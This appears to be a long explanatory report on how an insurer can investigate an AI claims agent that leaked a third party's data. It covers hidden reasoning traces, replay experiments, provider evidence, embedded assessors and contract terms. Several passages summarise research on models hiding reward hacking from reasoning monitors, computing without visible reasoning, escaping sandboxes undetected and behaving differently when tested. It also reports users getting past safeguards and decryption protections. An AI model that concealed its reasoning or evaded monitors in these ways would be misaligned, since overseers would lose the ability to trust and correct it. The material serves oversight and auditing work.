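The insurer pays for the hidden text as well. Anthropic bills for every reasoning token rather than for the shorter summary, and OpenAI includes its own count of reasoning tokens in each response. Customers cannot count these tokens themselves. Green found that the encrypted block grows when the model reasons for longer, so a short block with a large bill would look suspicious. However, a dishonest provider could pad the block. Under CoIn, a 2025 research proposal, the provider would have to cooperate by committing to the hidden tokens with a tree of hashes that an auditor could sample. PALACE,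 another proposal from 2025, estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer, so it works without the provider's cooperation but can expose only fairly large overcharging.

### Asking the agent to explain itself

On several Claude models, an agent can stop working if an engineer adds a `reasoning` field to its email tool to log an explanation with every email. Anthropic's classifiers may refuse the request under the category `reasoning_extraction`, which covers attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its output.

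Anthropic says the usual triggers for these refusals include a scratchpad for the model to fill in before answering, a reasoning or trace field in structured output or a tool's input, and a running log of the model's thoughts. The wording may be in a tool description written years ago for an older model. Anthropic bills these refusals even when it returns nothing, and it recommends no fallback model for them, so an engineer has to find the wording and change it.

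Customers may still ask for a short explanation, a summary of the actions taken or the evidence behind a result. The evidence is the most useful of these to an auditor because software can check it, unlike an explanation such as "I included the details relevant to the claim". For example, the email tool could have a field for the customer number of every row the agent relied on. If the agent listed only the addressee's row but the draft included the other driver's phone number, the harness could detect the contradiction and hold the email.

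### Why providers hide the trace

Anthropic's main reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its support article *Preserved thinking* says that distillers use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's reasoning, and that the models they train can acquire Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. Encryption alone did not stop them, because a user could edit the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. Anthropic therefore checks on its newest models that everything before each block is unchanged, and OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. Anthropic also points out that reasoning can contain private information, which a leaked readable transcript would expose.

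OpenAI gave a different reason in 2024, when it launched its first reasoning model, o1. It wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only if nobody has trained the model to make that reasoning presentable. If customers could read the traces, offensive or embarrassing remarks would become a commercial problem, and the provider would be tempted to train the model not to make them.

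*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models against a monitor that read their written reasoning led them to conceal their reward hacking. An auditor who read those traces could have wrongly concluded that the models were behaving honestly.

Developers find these reasons less convincing. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a coding agent's saved logs to inspect its reasoning and finding 600 characters of encrypted text. McCanna compares the summary to a picture that has lost detail through compression, and calls this "worth knowing before you promise anyone an audit trail". The warning is fair, though "not authentic" is too harsh for something that Anthropic labels as a summary. The legal scholar Christoph Winter argues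 more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that more capable AI must not come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it.

Providers have a strong case for not showing every trace to every customer, but a much weaker one for refusing to show a single trace, in confidence, to someone investigating one email. One trace is almost useless for training a rival model, and the provider would not have to train its own model on the investigator's reaction.

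### What a full trace would leave open

If the provider did hand over the trace, a sentence in it such as "the handler wants both drivers' details" would be an excellent lead, but finding no mention of the second driver would prove very little.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is models' need to write their reasoning down. UK AISI tested this by having models answer mathematics problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier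 models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

Choosing between two database rows is easy enough that a current model could pick the wrong one without writing anything about the choice. The trace would then not include the decision, even though it recorded everything the model wrote.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) show the same thing with a different test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They had 13 models answer questions immediately, then repeated the test with meaningless filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about any of them. Many models still did better with it, by up to 13 percentage points. On multi-step arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%.

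They then gave Opus 4.5 a hidden rule to write "N/A" instead of the answer to a multiplication problem whenever the correct product was odd. To follow the rule, the model has to work out whether the product is odd before writing it. The filler was only a count to 100, so a reader of the output would not have seen this reasoning. The model followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and was no less accurate on the problems it did answer.

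These are artificial tasks, and the gains are small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. In some settings the filler helped even when the model could not connect it to the question, so extra hidden computation can't fully explain the gains. Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that a model could hide real misconduct this way. The result still matters to an auditor, because computation can change the answer without leaving a readable sign in the text.

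Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When UK AISI told them to leave out particular content, recent models succeeded more often than older ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often a model omits something without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both abilities to ordinary steps in building a model. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its trace contains.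 OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. An insurer that found its current model's summaries helpful therefore can't assume that the next model's will be.

Traces still have some value as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes them as imperfect and possibly fragile, but recommends using them alongside other methods. An incriminating sentence in a trace deserves to be taken seriously, but finding none is no reassurance, especially when the auditor has only a summary, which may have left such a sentence out.

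Monitoring only an agent's actions also has limits. UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. An insurer's claims agent isn't told to escape, but an insurer that monitors only tool calls can't see the agent's reasoning either, and should expect to miss more as models improve.

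### Replaying the email

An investigator can instead test what makes the error more or less likely. This doesn't require an honest record of the model's reasons.

The investigator starts with the request that produced the email. It contains the insurer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the handler's message, the encrypted block from the model's first step and the two rows from the database. The investigator sends the same request several hundred times, with the mail server disconnected, and software counts how many drafts contain the other driver's data. The investigator then changes one thing and repeats the test.

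The providers' checks against distillation complicate rerunning the agent with an edited conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2, each reasoning block works only if the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged. In the claims agent's conversation, the database rows come after the block, so the investigator can edit them freely, but the instructions and the handler's message come before it. If the investigator changes either, the API returns an error or, if the insurer has chosen that setting, drops the block, and the model answers without its earlier reasoning. A different answer could then come from either the edit or the missing reasoning.

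The remedy is to run a second baseline that repeats the original request exactly but leaves out the reasoning block. The investigator then compares the results of edited instructions with that baseline rather than with the original.

A replay can also lose the agent's earlier reasoning without producing an error. Anthropic drops the reasoning blocks if the replay runs from a separate test account that isn't linked to the original. GPT-6.2 drops earlier reasoning if the end-user identifier differs from the original, so the replay has to use the claims handler's identifier. Both providers list dropped reasoning in the `input_transformations` field, which the investigator should check on every run.

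The insurer should also run the versions in random order over the same hours. If all the original requests ran on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, a fault on the provider's servers on one of those days could look like the effect of the edit. Before sending two real customers' records to the provider thousands of times, the insurer should replace those records with invented ones and confirm that the error rate stays about the same.

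The investigator can choose what to change by reading the summaries that come with the replays. If most of the summaries for bad drafts mention making the email complete, and few of the others do, any instruction about completeness is a good candidate. The summaries don't have to be faithful for this purpose, because the next round of replays will test whether the instruction matters.

### A worked example

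The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the database listed the other driver first and the policyholder second. The log of configuration changes also shows that, the day before the email, an engineer added the sentence "Make every email as complete as possible" to the agent's instructions. The investigator runs six versions of the request 400 times each.

| What the model receives | Earlier reasoning | Bad drafts in 400 runs |
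|---|---|---|
| The exact request | Kept | 24 (6.0%) |
| The policyholder's row first | Kept | 6 (1.5%) |
| The other driver's row removed | Kept | 0 |
| The exact request | Dropped | 26 (6.5%) |
| An unrelated sentence in place of the new one | Dropped | 8 (2.0%) |
| The handler's message reworded | Dropped | 25 (6.3%) |

At 15 cents a run, the price used earlier for the test suite, all 2,400 runs would cost $360.

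The insurer can see from the first line that the email was not a freak event. About one draft in 17 leaks data in this situation, and the true rate is probably between 4% and 9%. The third line confirms that the data came from the query's results, not from elsewhere in the conversation.

The order of the rows and the new sentence both matter. If neither had any effect, differences this large would appear less than 0.2% of the time. The investigator made five comparisons (the four edits and the dropped reasoning), so testing each at the usual 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at 1% lowers that chance to about 5%, and both results still pass.

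The investigator replaced the sentence instead of deleting it because deleting it would also have shortened the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments suggest that even irrelevant text can affect an answer, so the replacement should be about as long as the original.

Rewording the handler's message made no visible difference. With 400 runs of each version, though, the true effect could still be about three percentage points in either direction, so the test doesn't fully rule out the wording as a cause.

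### From rates to causes

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they know that a chemical raises the rate of a disease and want to know how many of the exposed patients would otherwise have stayed healthy. If the rate is r₁ with the suspected cause and r₀ without it, the share of cases due to the cause is at least

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

For the new sentence, this is (6.5 − 2.0) / 6.5, or about 69%. It is a minimum because the sentence may have prevented some bad drafts while causing others. The policyholder's email would therefore probably have been clean without the sentence. With these numbers of runs, however, the share could be anywhere from about 33% to 86%, so a lawyer could reasonably dispute even "more likely than not".

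The same calculation for the order of the rows gives 75%. The two shares add up to 144% because some bad drafts needed both the sentence and the unlucky order, so removing either would have prevented them. The insurer therefore can't use these percentages to divide the blame between the engineer who wrote the sentence and the one who wrote the query.

These findings are still enough to act on. The insurer can remove the new sentence, put the addressee's row first and, better still, change the query so that it returns the other driver's contact details only when the agent needs them. The model is also partly responsible, because it still made the mistake in 2% of drafts without the new sentence, although it had no instruction to include anyone else's data.

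The same method could help the insurer answer a claimant who exercises the right to an explanation.

### Where replay stops

Replays show what raises the rate of an error, but they can't establish what happened on one occasion. In this example, the exact request produces a good email 94% of the time. The policyholder's email went wrong partly because of a series of random choices among words, which nobody recorded or can repeat.

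Rare errors take many runs to study. If the leak had appeared in 0.5% of replays, and a change reduced this to 0.1%, the investigator would need about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 400 replays produce no bad drafts, the current rate is probably below 0.75%. The original email may then have been very bad luck, or the provider may have changed something since. The insurer's regular test suite might help to distinguish these explanations, but the investigator can't run more replays if the provider has retired the model.

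Long tasks are harder to investigate than a single email. When a run contains dozens of reasoning blocks, editing an early message invalidates every block after it. The investigator will usually do better to restart the task from the beginning and let the model reason afresh, using a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the original run. The model may take a different route and never reach the step that went wrong, so the investigator may need many more runs.

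The investigator also can't vary anything the insurer doesn't control. If the provider's own system message encouraged thoroughness, it would affect every version of the request, so comparing the versions wouldn't reveal its effect.

The rates also don't show why the model made the error. It may have confused the other driver's row with the policyholder's, or it may have identified the row correctly and included the data to be helpful. The investigator could test this by labelling the rows "addressee" and "third party", then adding "do not disclose" to the second label. If the leaks stopped with the first labels alone, confusion would be the more likely explanation. If they stopped only after "do not disclose" was added, the model had probably identified the row correctly but needed an instruction to keep the data private. A series of such tests can narrow the possibilities a good deal, but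 someone would have to examine the model's internal computations on the provider's side to observe the mistake as it happens.

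## Obtaining evidence from the provider

The replays gave the insurer a likely cause for the email, but it still has no evidence from the provider. If it asks, it will usually receive material that the provider prepared for all its customers, such as a security report and a system card. Neither will cover claims emails, but they can help rule out some explanations.

### Certificates

Procurement teams usually ask first for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant evaluates the provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also includes the accountant's tests of whether the controls worked over a period of months.

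Suppose the policyholder's lawyer suggests that someone at the provider tampered with the insurer's data. A SOC 2 Type 2 report showing that the provider restricts and logs its staff's access is some evidence against this, though the accountant tests only samples. The report doesn't show whether the model confuses one customer with another. "Processing integrity", one of the five SOC 2 categories, is optional and covers whether the service handles requests completely and correctly, not whether the model's answers are right.

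Before filing the report, someone at the insurer should check which services and dates it covers, what exceptions the accountant found, and which controls the provider expects customers to operate. Customers are typically responsible for protecting their API keys. Reports often exclude the cloud company whose machines the provider rents.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside body checks that it has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects failures. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the process and not its results, so two certified companies could sell models that leak data at very different rates. It lasts three years, with yearly checks, but a provider may replace a model much sooner. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks.

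Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, which adds detail to DORA, lets European financial firms use certificates and suppliers' audit reports as evidence. If a service supports a critical or important function, however, the firm may not rely on these alone over time.

### System cards and transparency scores

System cards are closer to what the insurer needs, because they describe the model itself. A card is good evidence of what the provider publicly claimed about a model at release, and a provider that made false claims would risk trouble with regulators and customers. But the provider ran the tests in its own harness with its own instructions, so the insurer can't assume that its claims agent will misbehave as rarely as the model did in those tests.

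Providers also choose what their cards include. In a review of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot that Anthropic's include (Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*). If a card doesn't mention a problem, the provider may have tested for it and found nothing, or may not have tested for it.

Outside specialists have found weaknesses even in longer documents. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's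 early warning threshold. METR had private data for this second review, and an insurer's compliance team with only the public version could hardly have made the same judgement.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and practices. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had made the criteria harder.

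| Company | Score in the 2025 index |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| xAI | 14 |

The three companies that supply most enterprise agents therefore disclose less than half of what the index covers. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models make fewer mistakes, and many of the points are for disclosures, such as energy use, that wouldn't help anyone investigate an email. The insurer would learn more from the individual criteria than from the totals.

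### Administrative logs and compliance APIs

Unlike certificates and system cards, a provider's administrative logs cover the insurer's own account. OpenAI's audit logs show who logged in, created an API key or changed a project's settings. If the mail server sent an email that the harness never recorded, the insurer could check the logs for whether a contractor had created a new key the evening before. Logging starts only once the account's owner turns it on, and the logs don't contain prompts or answers.

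Compliance APIs do export content. OpenAI and Anthropic built them mainly for the chat applications that employees use, so that a company can search its staff's conversations or pass them to its own archive. An insurer could use one to check another possible explanation for the policyholder's email, that a claims handler pasted both drivers' records into the chat app, asked for a draft and sent it by hand. The harness would have no record of those steps.

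The harness's log is still the main record for the agent itself, which calls the model directly. A compliance officer who sees "compliance API: enabled" on a checklist could easily assume otherwise.

### The provider's own dashboard

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build, run and govern agents. VentureBeat reported that Frontier's dashboards cover agents' success rates, accuracy and speed, and that its first customers included the American insurer State Farm. AWS sells a rival, Bedrock AgentCore, which works with models from several companies. Microsoft's Agent 365 tracks agents from Microsoft and other vendors.

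An auditor who relies on such a dashboard is relying on the supplier for evidence about its own product. If the model caused the leak, OpenAI could lose a customer, yet OpenAI would have decided what to measure and then collected and stored the evidence. The dashboard could mislead the auditor even if nobody falsified anything. The policyholder's email went to the right address and the mail server confirmed delivery, so a dashboard could reasonably count that run as a success.

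Providers can fairly reply that only they can see the whole run. When the agent's loop runs on the provider's machines, a customer's own tools miss the hosted searches, the sub-agents and the reasoning. Independent monitoring companies can see only what others send them.

That is a good reason to get the provider's data, but not to accept the provider's conclusions. The provider's records also have gaps. For example, they may not show which manager approved the draft.

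The insurer can check the dashboard's email count against the mail server's, as it does with its own log. This check can't verify what happened only on the provider's side, such as which rows a sub-agent received. The insurer should use the dashboard for daily operations and, for an audit, apply its own definition of success to the underlying events.

### What auditors could learn from inside the model

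Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits of AI systems need more than black-box access. Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will test a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so their results may not hold for the rest. The explanations they infer from outputs are often unreliable, and when they find a failure, they learn little about how to fix it.

With white-box access, an auditor can use three further kinds of method. The first is to calculate how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a bad answer and use the results to find inputs that make the model fail, which is usually much faster than guessing. The second is to train a copy of the model a little further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. The third is to study the model's internal computations. An investigator could look for a pattern inside the model that distinguishes the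 addressee from third parties, then suppress or strengthen it and see whether the email changes. This might settle whether the model had confused the two drivers, whereas replays can provide only suggestive evidence.

Later experiments give this argument mixed support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave four teams three days to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. But the experiment involved only four teams and one model, and the successful teams' advantage may have come from the training data as much as from the weights.

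*AuditBench* (2026) tested how well an AI agent could investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent did best with black-box tools that generated many different prompts, although tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. More access gives an auditor more methods, but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

White-box access has a clearer advantage when the model recognises that it is being tested. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with that recognition, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A customer cannot do this through an API.

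Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that outsiders should examine models during development. Testing the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The argument is convincing for dangers inside the laboratories but matters less to the insurer, whose agent uses only released models.

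### Why providers restrict access

Providers worry first about theft, because anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards or payment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors, while other details, such as how much computing power the company uses, are commercially sensitive. The provider's records also contain other customers' data.

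To address security concerns, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the provider's premises or use an interface that runs white-box tests without letting anyone download the weights. They also suggest contracts that penalise leaks. Providers have since begun to admit assessors under such arrangements. Security concerns therefore justify tight control over access, but they are a weak reason to refuse it to everyone.

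A bigger obstacle for an individual customer is the number of other customers who could ask for the same access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's recent assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks and involved around fifteen interviews. If 1,000 customers each carried out an assessment of that size in one year, Anthropic would have to host the equivalent of more than 500 full-time auditors. A provider can reasonably refuse to do that and still admit a few assessors on behalf of all its customers.

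### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models for years, usually on the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved what its assessors published, for confidentiality and accuracy. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the resulting post.

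METR also ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to raw reasoning from their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

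METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions and explain which of them depended on the missing evidence, so readers have an informed opinion that they can't check. Shareholders accept much the same from a company's financial auditors, though those auditors follow established standards and can lose their licences.

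OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Their tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including their use in its own research | Anthropic applies the agreed redaction categories |
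| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their training or safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions; it must confirm what staff say in conversation, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
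| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal computations, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

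*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot, which starts in early December. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

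OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right.

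OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The delay is sensible for problems that attackers could exploit, but a customer whose agent runs on the faulty model would want a private warning in the meantime.

### The White House Accord

Providers should soon have more auditors. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an external auditor to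 do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalties for missing a date. The deadlines also do not entitle a customer to read an auditor's findings. The insurer should ask its provider for at least the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a summary of the conclusions.

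### How much assurance an audit gives

An "auditor" may do anything from a week of testing to years of supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels intended to make the difference clear. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as evaluators were already doing. At higher levels, they see more and rely less on the company's claims. Level 4 means continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

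When a salesperson mentions an independent audit, the levels suggest that the insurer should ask how long it lasted and whether the auditors could see internal records and question staff or took the company's statements on trust. Even a level 4 audit would verify only the provider's claims about its own models and practices. METR and Transluce will not have tested the insurer's instructions or the query that returns both drivers' rows.

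### Contract terms worth asking for

The insurer needs a contractual right to evidence about its own agent. Few negotiated contracts are public, so the last column of this table is a judgement about what a large customer could plausibly obtain.

| Term | What published terms or the law already provide | What a large customer could try to add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Notice before a model retires, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Warning of changes to safety classifiers, hidden instructions and serving software |
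| Retention on request | Fixed retention periods | A hold on named requests until an investigation ends |
| Incident disclosure | Notice of personal data breaches, under the GDPR | Notice of faults in the model's answers, with times and affected requests |
| Log access | Usage exports and administrative logs | The provider's own routing and classifier records for named requests |
| Pooled audits | Permission for financial firms to use them, under DORA's detailed rules | A say in the scope |
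| Help in investigations | Customer support | A deadline for answers, and a confidential review of the reasoning trace |

Notice is easiest to get for events that providers already announce. A clause requiring 30 days' notice of other changes needs an exception for emergencies, because no provider will wait that long to block a new attack. The exception could still require notice within a day of the change.

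Under zero data retention, the provider has no prompt or answer to preserve, so the clause requiring it to hold records should at least cover the technical record of which model and classifiers handled the request. That record needn't contain any customer's data.

Incident clauses need to define "incident" carefully. The GDPR requires a processor to tell its customer about a personal data breach without undue delay, but a fault that makes answers worse is not in itself a breach. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic could work out what share of requests on each platform had gone to the wrong servers. A provider that can do this can probably also identify many of the affected customers, at least while it still has the records.

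Pooled audits have the best precedent. Delegated Regulation 2024/1773 explicitly allows financial firms to audit a supplier together, and European banks and insurers have already examined Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. The supplier deals with one team instead of dozens, and the members share the cost. A similar group could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the change records and incident reports that matter to agents. It might also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, as Transluce will.

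To get the provider's help in investigations, the insurer can borrow wording from the European Commission's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025. The high-risk version obliges the supplier to help explain how the system reached a particular decision about a person. The explanation should cover the main factors and the changes to the input that would have produced a different result. The clauses are voluntary and were written for suppliers of complete systems. A model provider would probably refuse to explain every email, but it might agree to let an independent investigator read one reasoning trace in confidence.

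Whoever negotiates a right to obtain evidence from the provider should read the confidentiality clause closely. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with safety assessors. One excerpt treats the assessor's own work as OpenAI's confidential information, and another permits disclosure required by law or a court order. If an insurer's investigator signed similar terms, the insurer could give the findings to a court that ordered it to, but might be unable to show them to the policyholder. The contract should therefore allow disclosure to supervisors, courts and the people affected.

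How much of this evidence a customer gets depends largely on its size. A large bank can offer millions in spending and the use of its name on the provider's website. It can also point out that without the audit rights DORA requires, it may not be able to use the service for a critical function. A small insurer has the same legal duties if DORA applies to it, but usually has to accept the provider's online terms.

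A small firm's best chance of getting evidence is probably to buy the model through a cloud company. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft offer regulated financial customers standard contract supplements with audit rights, because big banks demanded them years ago. The insurer must check that the supplement covers the particular model, since some cloud marketplaces sell models under the developer's own terms. It can also join a pooled audit or complain through its trade association. Providers sometimes change their rules when many customers object, as Anthropic did in September when it relaxed its retention rule.

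Contract length also affects what a customer can negotiate. Tatyana Mamut, who runs the agent-monitoring company Wayfound, told VentureBeat that businesses had stopped signing multi-year AI contracts because they wanted the freedom to switch. A one-year contract lets a small insurer ask for better terms each year, although a provider will concede more to a customer that commits for longer. If the insurer can win only one or two terms, it should start with the technical records for named requests and prompt notice of faults. Both take the provider little effort, and either could have shortened the investigation of the policyholder's email.

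## Reducing dependence on one provider

No contract term would have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after releasing the model, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

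Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone's access because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform the next day, with the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. The restored model had a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

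An insurer whose claims agent ran only on Fable 5 would have lost the agent for nearly three weeks. Buying the same model through a second cloud would not have helped. Anthropic's fallback setting presumably would not have helped either, because only a classifier's refusal triggers it. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an insurer that had already tested its agent on Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched that evening.

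The insurer can depend less on one provider in four ways. From least to most effort, it can keep control of its harness, logs and tests; route requests through a gateway; qualify a second provider; or run an open-weight model itself.

### Keeping the harness, logs and tests

An insurer that owns its agent's logs and tests can use a single provider and still keep most of its evidence when it leaves that provider. The logs still record what the agent did and in what context, and the insurer can run the tests on the next model to check whether it follows the same rules.

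The main drawback is the time engineers spend maintaining the loop, which is short but has to be updated as the provider's API changes. Anthropic's migration guide describes the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 as "mostly drop-in", yet the newer model returns an error if the harness forces it to call a tool. A claims agent that forced the model to use the email tool would have stopped working after the move.

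Owning the harness doesn't keep the agent running when the model becomes unavailable. The insurer can also lose its independence gradually, as engineers adopt the provider's features one at a time until the harness works only with that provider. The features are hard to resist because some greatly improve performance.

### What retained reasoning is worth

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on its public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to that harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the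 oldest moves.

OpenAI reran the games through its own API with two settings changed, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compaction condensed the history when it grew too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Scores depend on how few actions the model needs compared with people, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

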